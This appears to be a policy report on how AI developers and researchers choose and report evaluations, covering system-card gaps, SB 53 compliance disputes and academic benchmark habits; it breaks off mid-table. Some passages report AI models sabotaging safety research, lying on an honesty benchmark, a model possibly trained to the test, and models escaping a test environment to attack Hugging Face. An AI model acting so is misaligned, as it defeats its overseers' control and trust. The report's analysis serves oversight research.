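In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers had published about their models' dangerous abilities. It found no published evaluations of these abilities for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu's GLM-4. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and cyber risks but gave no figures. Google devoted eight pages to these and similar risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI 16 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic 36 for its Claude 4 models.

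Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the three longest reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. McCaslin, Righetti and others had drawn up the standard with experts from government, universities and AI companies. It covers which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked it, how they drew out the model's abilities, what the scores were, how people did on the same questions and what the developer concluded. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and by computers.

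Two analysts judged most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part. The results for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23. Google's was 5 of 19, which WMDP and at least one other test reached.

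None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three omissions:

- **An example question.** Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning.
- **Full details of elicitation.** Readers could not judge whether a more determined tester would have got higher scores.
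- **A result that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not say which combination of results would have led it to a different overall judgement.

The reports' most important omission for judging whether a test is informative is which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reader who does not know which results would have worried the developer cannot tell whether the test could have produced them.

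Smaller omissions could also change a reader's impression. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed a small improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more alarming. One of the human scores came from a harder version of its test, so that comparison was not quite fair to the experts.

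OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when asked to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's designers later had the models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. This is weak evidence that OpenAI deliberately understated o3's ability, because OpenAI named the format it had used and the designers had not yet published their recommendation on format. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained how it had made a different test harder by removing the multiple-choice options.

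Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and they came from companies already more open than most. All three also predate the publication of STREAM, so the developers were not ignoring a known standard. STREAM covers only benchmarks, so Anthropic got no credit for its study of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. Reuel and colleagues found the opposite for environmental costs. Both can be right, since the companies that Reed and colleagues studied had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks.

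### Repeating a test and tracing it to a product

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of about 100,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to run the test again. For most tests, this meant the limit on how much text the model could produce and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

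At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the text limit was missing for 95.6%. Without the text limit, a reader cannot tell whether the model or a tight limit caused a low score.

In 180 cases where a developer and a third party both reported the same model's result on the same benchmark, the third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The database's software may sometimes have missed details in footnotes, so the developers' true figure is probably slightly above zero.

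For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so outsiders seldom provided a check. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of the 181 sets of scores disagreed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements could be due to chance, because the threshold did not account for the number of questions in each test. More encouragingly, developers were the only source much less often for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%).

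Even a result that outsiders can repeat may describe a different version of the model than the one on sale. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell online access to their models. They asked 29 questions about how each company identifies its models, announces changes and connects its safety tests to the versions customers use. The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

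| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
| Comparisons of safety results between versions | 6 |
| The exact version it evaluated, under a name customers can request | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that they are using the version it evaluated | 0 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has 40 pages of results under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a dated version of GPT-5, but OpenAI did not say which one produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it released ten versions of the underlying system. Anthropic is the only company in the third row, and it qualified only in part. Some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This makes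 the figures harder to trace to a single version but less likely to understate dangerous capabilities.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for it. Abraham and Bucknall could see only public information, so a regulator with access to a company's records might make connections that they could not. The obstacle does not seem technical. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, gives each version a unique code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model has not changed.

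The last row also shows that Cohere's terms of service forbid benchmarking outright, and that five other companies have clauses against building competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Cohere came second in the overall scores, so a company can document its models well and still prevent others from checking them.

### Bad results under reassuring headings

Developers sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card also disclosed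 that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in text and at handling conversations about self-harm.

The reviewers objected that Anthropic had given these results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, which they considered the clearest case of presenting the model more favourably than the evidence supported. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software or on more computing power than customers can use.

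Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about test questions that had leaked into training data, although Anthropic had stopped giving some details from its earlier system cards. Critics can find more to object to in a long system card than in a short one. If reviews like this brought Anthropic more criticism than companies that publish less, developers would have a reason to write shorter cards. Whether a headline is too reassuring is also partly a matter of taste, and readers who reach the results can disagree with it.

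### Possible reasons for the gaps

Strategic omission best explains the decline in environmental reporting. Developers had published these figures before, so they knew how to produce them, and an interviewee said that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Strategic omission may also explain why AI agent developers report so much about abilities and so little about safety. Carelessness or haste seems a more likely reason for missing benchmark details, because developers could have copied the number of questions or the experts' scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and most of these facts would not have embarrassed anyone.

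The lack of a usable method is a real obstacle to reporting on privacy and the working conditions of data labellers. Only 8% of developers' reports in the study by Reuel and colleagues covered labour, and outsiders hardly covered it either. If outsiders could easily measure labour conditions, more of them probably would have. But they depend on developers for basic facts, such as how many people a developer hired and in which countries, and developers don't need a new method to supply those.

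Developers have good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, and perhaps also the prompts that got the most out of a model. Reed and colleagues suggest that such prompts could help attackers or be commercially valuable. They recommend that developers publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, and show the full elicitation details to an independent third party that can vouch for them. The need for secrecy does not explain why a company would omit its carbon emissions or the temperature setting it used for a mathematics benchmark.

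Product differences explain much of the variety in announcements, but not the differences among system cards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used versions of the same virology test on general-purpose chatbots. Google reported the margin of error but not the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the human scores but not the margin of error. No technical or security barrier kept any of them from including both, since at least one competitor had published whichever figure they left out.

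### Reporting without a legal duty

Much of this evidence weakens the case that reporting laws are to blame for uninformative reports. Companies were already leaving out details, choosing their own benchmarks and putting good news first when reporting was largely voluntary. Environmental reporting shrank when no law required it. A legal duty would at least have kept some emissions figures public, even if each company had picked the method that made its emissions look lowest.

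If, as the interviews suggest, some companies evaluate a risk only when it helps sales or when "regulation forces us", then risks that do not affect sales may go untested unless testing is mandatory. One interviewee from a non-profit said the field lacked legislation. The economic models in which compulsory disclosure discourages testing assume that a company would otherwise have tested voluntarily, and that assumption looks doubtful for environmental impact and bias.

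However, the remark about regulation suggests only that a mandate increases the number of evaluations, not that it makes them more informative.

### Reports since SB 53 took effect

Comparing system cards from before and after January 2026 would help show how much a mandate changes, but no such study seems to have appeared. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe generating evidence for future policy as one of SB 53's aims, but the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that California's own anonymised reports begin only in January 2027.

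Developers' response to a related law hints at how they may handle safety reporting. AB 2013, which took effect in California on the same day as SB 53, requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted something, with varying levels of detail. Google's brief statement covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. So the law got large companies to publish, though not necessarily in detail. They may be vaguer about training data than about safety tests, because copyright holders are suing several of them over the data they used.

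Most of the public evidence on compliance with SB 53 comes from allegations by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the group first accused the company of violating the law. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a "High" cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its tests had shown no such ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

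OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the model's ability to work independently and was relying on substitute tests, so its decision about safeguards depended on an evaluation it knew was imperfect. It had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as High risk without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to independent work, it would have needed the extra safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though some outside researchers who read it thought it was clear.

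The second dispute concerns tests that may not have taken place. In May 2026 OpenAI responded to the law by publishing a new framework, in which it promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk, which suggests it was not trying to hide all bad news. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

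OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately or not at all. Outsiders cannot tell which, just as New York's job applicants cannot tell why an employer has posted no audit.

Gallagher describes other cases in which a company decided that a test or threshold did not apply. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered the update, then said it had run additional ones that confirmed the model was safe to launch.

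In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, and argued that the rule did not apply to models designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. The model may have become more honest, but training for the test would also produce a score this close to the published limit.

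Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could then keep its detailed promises in a document the state cannot enforce. As an advocacy group, the Midas Project has an interest in finding violations, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on any of its claims.

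Some researchers expect the law to work better than these disputes suggest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim turns out to be false. The Midas Project's complaints partly support this, since they were possible only because OpenAI had put its promises in writing. But a written record is most useful against false statements and broken promises, and does little about weak tests.

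California's Attorney General has not said whether he is investigating the missing risk tiers. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the July incident, in which the escaped models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

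The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. If this is true, OpenAI's public account of its testing was wrong about whether the models were contained, which is more basic than the choice of benchmark, and outsiders found out only because the models attacked another company.

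## The same preference in published research

Academic researchers also choose tests and publish results, but no law like California's SB 53 requires them to. Their papers have to satisfy reviewers, mostly other researchers in the same field. If academics also favour convenient tests, reporting laws cannot be the only reason that AI developers favour them. Reviews of research on explainable AI, medical language models, benchmark design and machine translation all suggest that academics do, although the most striking figure in these reviews probably makes the preference look stronger than it is.

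### Tests with people and patients' records

Explainable AI research tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. For instance, a method might highlight the words in a medical record that most influenced a diagnosis. The obvious way to test whether this helps is to show doctors the highlighted record and see how they interpret it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked for papers that reported such a test.

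They spent three months with a professional librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers. The search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253 and agreed that 16 were off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their method with people and 109 had not. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

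The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "trial", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned a "user study" would have counted as untested unless it also contained one of the phrases searched for. Some of the 18,254 papers also use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a test with users. Suh and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw precisely, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

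Among the smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite, one found no empirical testing in any of 23 workshop papers. Another looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated its method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five seems a better estimate for those conferences than 0.7%, but it still means that most of the papers never tested their explanations on the people meant to understand them.

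Some of the 109 papers argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others compared their method's output with labels people had already written. Using existing labels is cheaper than recruiting new participants, but it cannot show whether anyone understands the explanation.

Tests with people can be convenient too. Of the 128 papers that ran one, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some papers used only two or three experts, and many recruited college students, although such tools are often intended for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Almost any method would pass a test like that, so readers learn very little from a pass.

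Medical researchers can test a language model on exam questions or on the records of real patients. Bedi and colleagues, in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review in the medical journal JAMA, covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used real patient data. The others used exam questions, cases invented by clinicians or questions written by experts. The most common task, in 44.5% of the studies, was to test a model's medical knowledge, for example with questions from the US licensing exam. (The 5% describes the data and the 44.5% describes the task, so the two figures are not shares of the same breakdown.)

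The studies also concentrated on accuracy, which was a main measure in 95.4% of them. By comparison, 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxic language, and 4.6% at practical matters of deployment. Only 1.2%, or about six studies, examined calibration and uncertainty, which concern whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A doctor would want to know this, because a model that is right nine times in ten is much more useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. Only four studies looked at writing clinical notes, although several American health systems had already started using language models for this.

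Testing a model in use can reveal things that no exam would. Bedi and colleagues cite a study of a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used the drafts only about 20% of the time. Their burnout scores improved, but they saved no time.

The reviewers, with help from GPT-4, classified most studies from the title and abstract and read the methods section only when they disagreed, so they may have missed some uses of patient data. The review also ends 15 months after ChatGPT's launch, and a researcher can put exam questions to a chatbot much sooner than a hospital can approve the use of its records.

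More recent reviews have found more real data. *Accountability for large language models in health care*, an article from September 2026, cites a systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies published up to September 2025, of which 1,048 used real patient data. Reviews of single specialties, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, give similar or somewhat higher shares:

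| Review | Studies | Share using real patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 519 | 5% |
| Review cited in *Accountability for large language models in health care* | 4,609 | 23% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* | 187 | 24% |
| *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* | 31 | 32% |

The reviews searched different literatures and may have defined real data differently, so the rise from 5% to 23% is only a rough indication of progress. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a review from August 2026, also reports that studies using clinical records are beginning to appear, along with a few that follow patients forward in time. But only 19 of the 4,609 studies were randomised trials on real patients. The qualities studies measure have hardly changed. In the ophthalmology review, 94.1% of studies measured accuracy and 2.7% measured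 calibration and uncertainty.

Exam scores have become less useful for telling models apart. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), leading models now score around 90% or more on multiple-choice medical exams. Yet *Accountability for large language models in health care* cites a report in which members of the public using a language model identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. As in the biology studies with novices, a model's own score was a poor guide to what people could do with it.

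### Reused questions and copied scores

Developers' reports use many benchmarks from published research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers had built 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522, and had 29 experts sort and read those that remained.

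Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from an existing benchmark. Many also relied on convenience sampling, taking questions from whatever dataset was easy to get instead of first deciding what the questions should cover. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks did this exclusively and another 27.0% did it in part, but elsewhere in the paper they give 27.0% as the total, so the share is either about a quarter or about two-fifths.

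How much this matters depends on the source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Old exam questions are also more likely to be in a model's training data.

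Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used a statistical test or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. On a 500-question benchmark, where a typical score has a random error of about 1.9 points, the gap between two equally good models has an error of about 2.7 points if their errors are independent. One model will therefore often appear to lead by two or three points through luck alone. A researcher can calculate this uncertainty in minutes from existing scores, so a lack of money does not explain why so few papers reported it.

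About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why that comparison is useful. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

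Safety benchmarks can fail to measure safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an essay on biases in AI research, cites a study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mainly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could improve its score on such a benchmark just by making its model more capable, which may well make the model more dangerous.

The review by Bean and colleagues has weaknesses. Two people who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Many designers also did take care over their questions, and 55.2% of the benchmarks used at least some questions deliberately selected to cover the subject.

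Machine translation provides a longer record of researchers relying on a convenient measure. BLEU, an automatic score from 2002, counts the short runs of words that a system's output shares with a human translation. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covers 769 conference papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used it alone, without another automatic score or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, that second share was 82.1%.

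During the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new automatic scores meant to match human judgement better than BLEU. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these scores never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences that Marie and colleagues covered.

To show what can go wrong, Marie and colleagues rescored entries to a 2020 translation contest with BLEU and with chrF, another free automatic score, which compares runs of characters. These are the results for two Japanese-to-English systems:

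| | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| NiuTrans | 26.6 | 0.535 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 25.5 | 0.536 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT, same translations with the text split into words differently and punctuation standardised | 27.8 | 0.541 |

NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT, which most papers would treat as good evidence that it is the better system. The two were too close to separate on chrF, and the contest's human judges put Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

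The last two rows of the table score the same translations. A change in how the scoring software handled the text added 2.3 points, twice the gap between the two systems. This matters because nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the older systems, and it was often unclear whether all the scores had been calculated the same way. Copying also ruled out a proper significance test, which needs the original translations. The share of papers with such a test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

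Many translation researchers have since turned to learned metrics such as COMET, which scores translations using a neural network trained on human ratings. BLEU remains in use, partly because it allows comparison with older papers.

### Why researchers choose these tests

Cost and speed partly explain this preference. A BLEU score takes seconds to compute and is almost free once the reference translation exists. Testing an explanation on pilots requires recruiting pilots, and a realistic medical test usually needs clinicians to write the cases. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, such medical tests are also expensive to extend to new conditions or to update when clinical standards change.

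But researchers could have computed chrF as easily as BLEU, with the same free software. Marie and colleagues think researchers stayed with BLEU because earlier papers had used it, or because they felt they knew what a one-point improvement meant. Anyone who switched to a better score could no longer compare their results with those of hundreds of earlier papers, while most of the benefit would go to the field as a whole. Every paper that reported BLEU also gave the next researcher another reason to report it. Many papers copied scores that might not have been comparable, so the BLEU comparisons were often unsound, but researchers still needed them to get published.

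Reviewers sometimes insisted on BLEU scores. Marie and colleagues quote a 2017 conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR, a rival automatic score, but not BLEU. They add that reviewers may even ask for other scores to be dropped. Reviewers may also care more about a system's performance than about its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which performance-related values appeared far more often than users' rights and ethical principles.

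A study with people is also more likely to produce a null result, meaning one that shows no significant effect. Suppose a new kind of explanation improves people's decisions by half a standard deviation. An experiment with 20 people in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting this, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 people in each group. By contrast, a researcher whose method raises a model's accuracy from 75% to 77% on 10,000 automatically marked questions has about a 91% chance of a significant result, although the improvement may make no difference to anybody.

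Null results are hard to publish. Reviews of published papers cannot show how many null results went unpublished, but drug research gives some idea of the possible scale. Nearly all the positive antidepressant trials that Dahm and colleagues discuss appeared in journals, but very few of the negative or questionable ones were published as negative or questionable. A researcher who expects journals to treat null results this way has a good reason to pick a test that will probably find an effect. A milder kind of selection is also possible in the medical literature on language models. According to *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, most of the studies it covered asked the model each question only once and did not check how much the answers varied, which raises the concern that some authors reported only the best answers.

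A null result can be useful. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI, and informed forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk in response. But that trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. A null result from 20 students would persuade few people, so researchers who can afford only a small study have the most reason to avoid null results.

### Checking a cheap test against a costly one

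A field can sensibly use cheap tests most of the time. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) argues that medical benchmarks provide low-cost, repeatable evidence about specific abilities and can reveal failures early. If a cheap test reliably gives the same answer as an expensive study, repeating the study for every new system wastes money. The high share of cheap tests in these reviews is therefore less worrying than how seldom researchers checked them. For example, only 31.2% of the benchmark papers Bean and colleagues read compared their results with a more realistic setting.

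Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, ran such a check on HotpotQA, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. A system has to answer a question using extracts from Wikipedia and explain its answer by picking out the sentences that support it. A computer marks both against the ones that people selected earlier.

The researchers took ten real entries from the leaderboard and made five artificial ones to cover extreme cases, such as correct answers with random explanations. They then paid 75 people to judge the output. Each person saw 25 questions from one system and rated whether the answer was correct and whether the explanation helped.

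The cheap automatic scores worked for answers. Schuff and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, and found that the four automatic scores for answers fell into one group with people's ratings of correctness. Someone who only wants to know which system gives more correct answers could reasonably use an automatic score and save the cost of 75 participants. The artificial systems may have made the agreement look stronger than it is among real systems, because any sensible measure can tell perfect answers from random ones.

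The automatic scores did much worse on explanations. Schuff and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of systems and asks whether two measures put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

so the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A coin toss would give 50%. Most of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5, which means that the two put fewer than three pairs in four in the same order. The score that determines a system's place on the leaderboard combines answers and explanations, and in the factor analysis it did not group with any human rating.

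That score's correlation with human ratings also seemed to weaken with use. When Schuff and colleagues looked at entries from successive 12-month periods, the correlation fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative. They interpret this as Goodhart's law, since everyone on the leaderboard was competing to raise the same number. They may be right, but the study included only ten real systems, so each period can have included only a few. A correlation can also weaken because the later entries are all good and similar in quality, as in the benign case Majka and El-Mhamdi describe.

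Even the human study in this comparison was something of a shortcut, because participants mostly rated explanations instead of using them to make real decisions. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted one decision-support system more and thought it more helpful but performed significantly better with the other, so a researcher who relied on their opinions would have picked the wrong system.

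Showing that one score is a good substitute for asking people does not show that a related score is too. In HotpotQA, the answer scores were a good substitute but the explanation scores were not, even though both use the same kind of marking and appear on the same leaderboard.

### Research as a baseline for reporting laws

In these four fields, people choose convenient tests even when no law requires them to report anything. Repealing SB 53 would not remove the habit, which also appears in developers' voluntary reports.

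The medical studies are the most useful here because many of them tested ChatGPT or another model that the researchers had not built. Those researchers had no product to protect, but they still used exam questions far more often than patients' records. Cost, speed and the need to publish therefore seem to be enough to produce the preference, even without a wish to look safe. If so, handing the tests to independent evaluators would remove only one of a developer's reasons for choosing weak tests.

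The four reviews don't show that a legal duty to report makes the preference stronger, because none of them compares researchers who had such a duty with researchers who did not. Researchers also have different incentives from developers. Discovering that a famous model is dangerous gives a researcher a paper that many people will read, but it gives the model's developer a serious problem. A reporting law could push developers towards weaker tests, as the effort model predicts under some conditions, or it could get them to run tests that they would otherwise have skipped.

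BLEU comes closest to a mandate, because reviewers expected it and authors supplied it. Over the decade, authors reported other automatic scores alongside it less often, and after 2016 far fewer of them tested whether their results were statistically significant. We would expect this if a compulsory figure displaces better evidence. But reviewers did not start asking for BLEU on a known date, so we cannot compare evaluations from before and after. Either of two other changes could also have led to hastier evaluation. Neural networks replaced older translation methods in the middle of the decade, and the number of papers in the survey rose from 53 for 2010 to 103 for 2020.

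To measure the effect of a reporting law, a researcher would need to follow developers that the law covers and similar ones that it does not. California's revenue threshold of $500 million creates two such groups. Let $L$ be the share of informative tests among those that large developers report, and $S$ the same share for smaller ones. The estimated effect of the law is then

$$(L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}})-(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})$$

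Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share falls from 40% to 30% at large developers and from 40% to 34% at smaller ones. The law would account for 4 of the 10 percentage points lost at large developers. The other 6 would come from something that affected all developers, such as models improving faster than researchers can design good tests.

This comparison would be difficult in practice. Few companies train models large enough to include, and the smaller companies differ from the larger ones in more than revenue. SB 53 does not require smaller developers to publish test results, so the comparison group would include only those that chose to publish. Someone would also have to judge which tests were informative, preferably without knowing who ran them or when.

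The share of tests that are informative can also mislead. If a large developer reported ten tests before the law, four of them informative, and 20 afterwards, six of them informative, the share would fall from 40% to 30%. The public would still have two more informative tests than before, though the six might be harder to find among the other 14.

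## Reporting rules meant to keep evaluations informative

Most proposals for better reporting rules take one decision away from the developer, such as who writes the questions or who does the audit. Hardly anyone has tried these rules on frontier AI. The best evidence comes from drug trials and pollution audits, where governments and researchers have tried similar rules and measured the effects.

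### Stating why a test matters

The mildest rule lets the developer choose any test but requires it to explain the choice. The report would have to state the claim about risk, why the test bears on that claim and which result would have changed the decision. For example, a developer using WMDP might claim that its model could not help a novice produce a virus. It might argue that a model without knowledge of published virology could not guide anyone through the work, and add that a score above the experts' would have led it to pay for a laboratory trial. The developer could not honestly give this explanation if its model already outscored the experts.

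Staufer and colleagues turned the idea into a template, the audit card, which a developer can add to a system card. It covers the justification, assumptions and limitations behind an evaluation. It also covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, developers also state which results would have changed the conclusion. A simple template can also expose a gap. In *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), the example card for one small model has "N.A." throughout its safety section.

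Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 18 gave some justification for their methods, usually in general terms. Only 12 stated any assumptions, and none explained what change to the model would make its results out of date. The average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so a fixed company secrecy policy cannot explain all the omissions.

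Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, official guidance and company policies. Only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, such as how the developer chose and paid the auditors, and only two covered the auditors' access and resources. All six company policies covered the justification for methods, but only one of the six sets of government rules, the EU's, did so. The survey predates SB 53 and used a draft of the EU code.

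Evaluators seldom have time to write a justification before a release. The ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues also suggested that policymakers read evaluation reports only for the main points, so other evaluators would be the main readers of a longer explanation.

A developer could satisfy the rule by pasting the same paragraph into every report, or by naming a threshold that no current model could reach. A regulator could make this harder by asking for the probability that a dangerous model would pass the test. A developer that answers 90% admits that a pass means little, while a later laboratory trial could contradict an answer of 20%. But a developer could still run a second test and leave it out of the report if it disliked the result.

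### Registering tests before running them

Under a registration rule, the developer would record each test before it knew the result, including the scoring method, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It would have to publish every registered run, so it could no longer report only the best of ten versions or choose the pass mark after seeing the score. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors register their own protocols.

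American drug companies have worked under such a rule since the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). They must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The federal registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of them fell outside the requirements. The exemptions include observational studies and phase 1 trials, the earliest drug trials.

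*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the act did not cover with later ones that it did:

| | Before the act applied | After |
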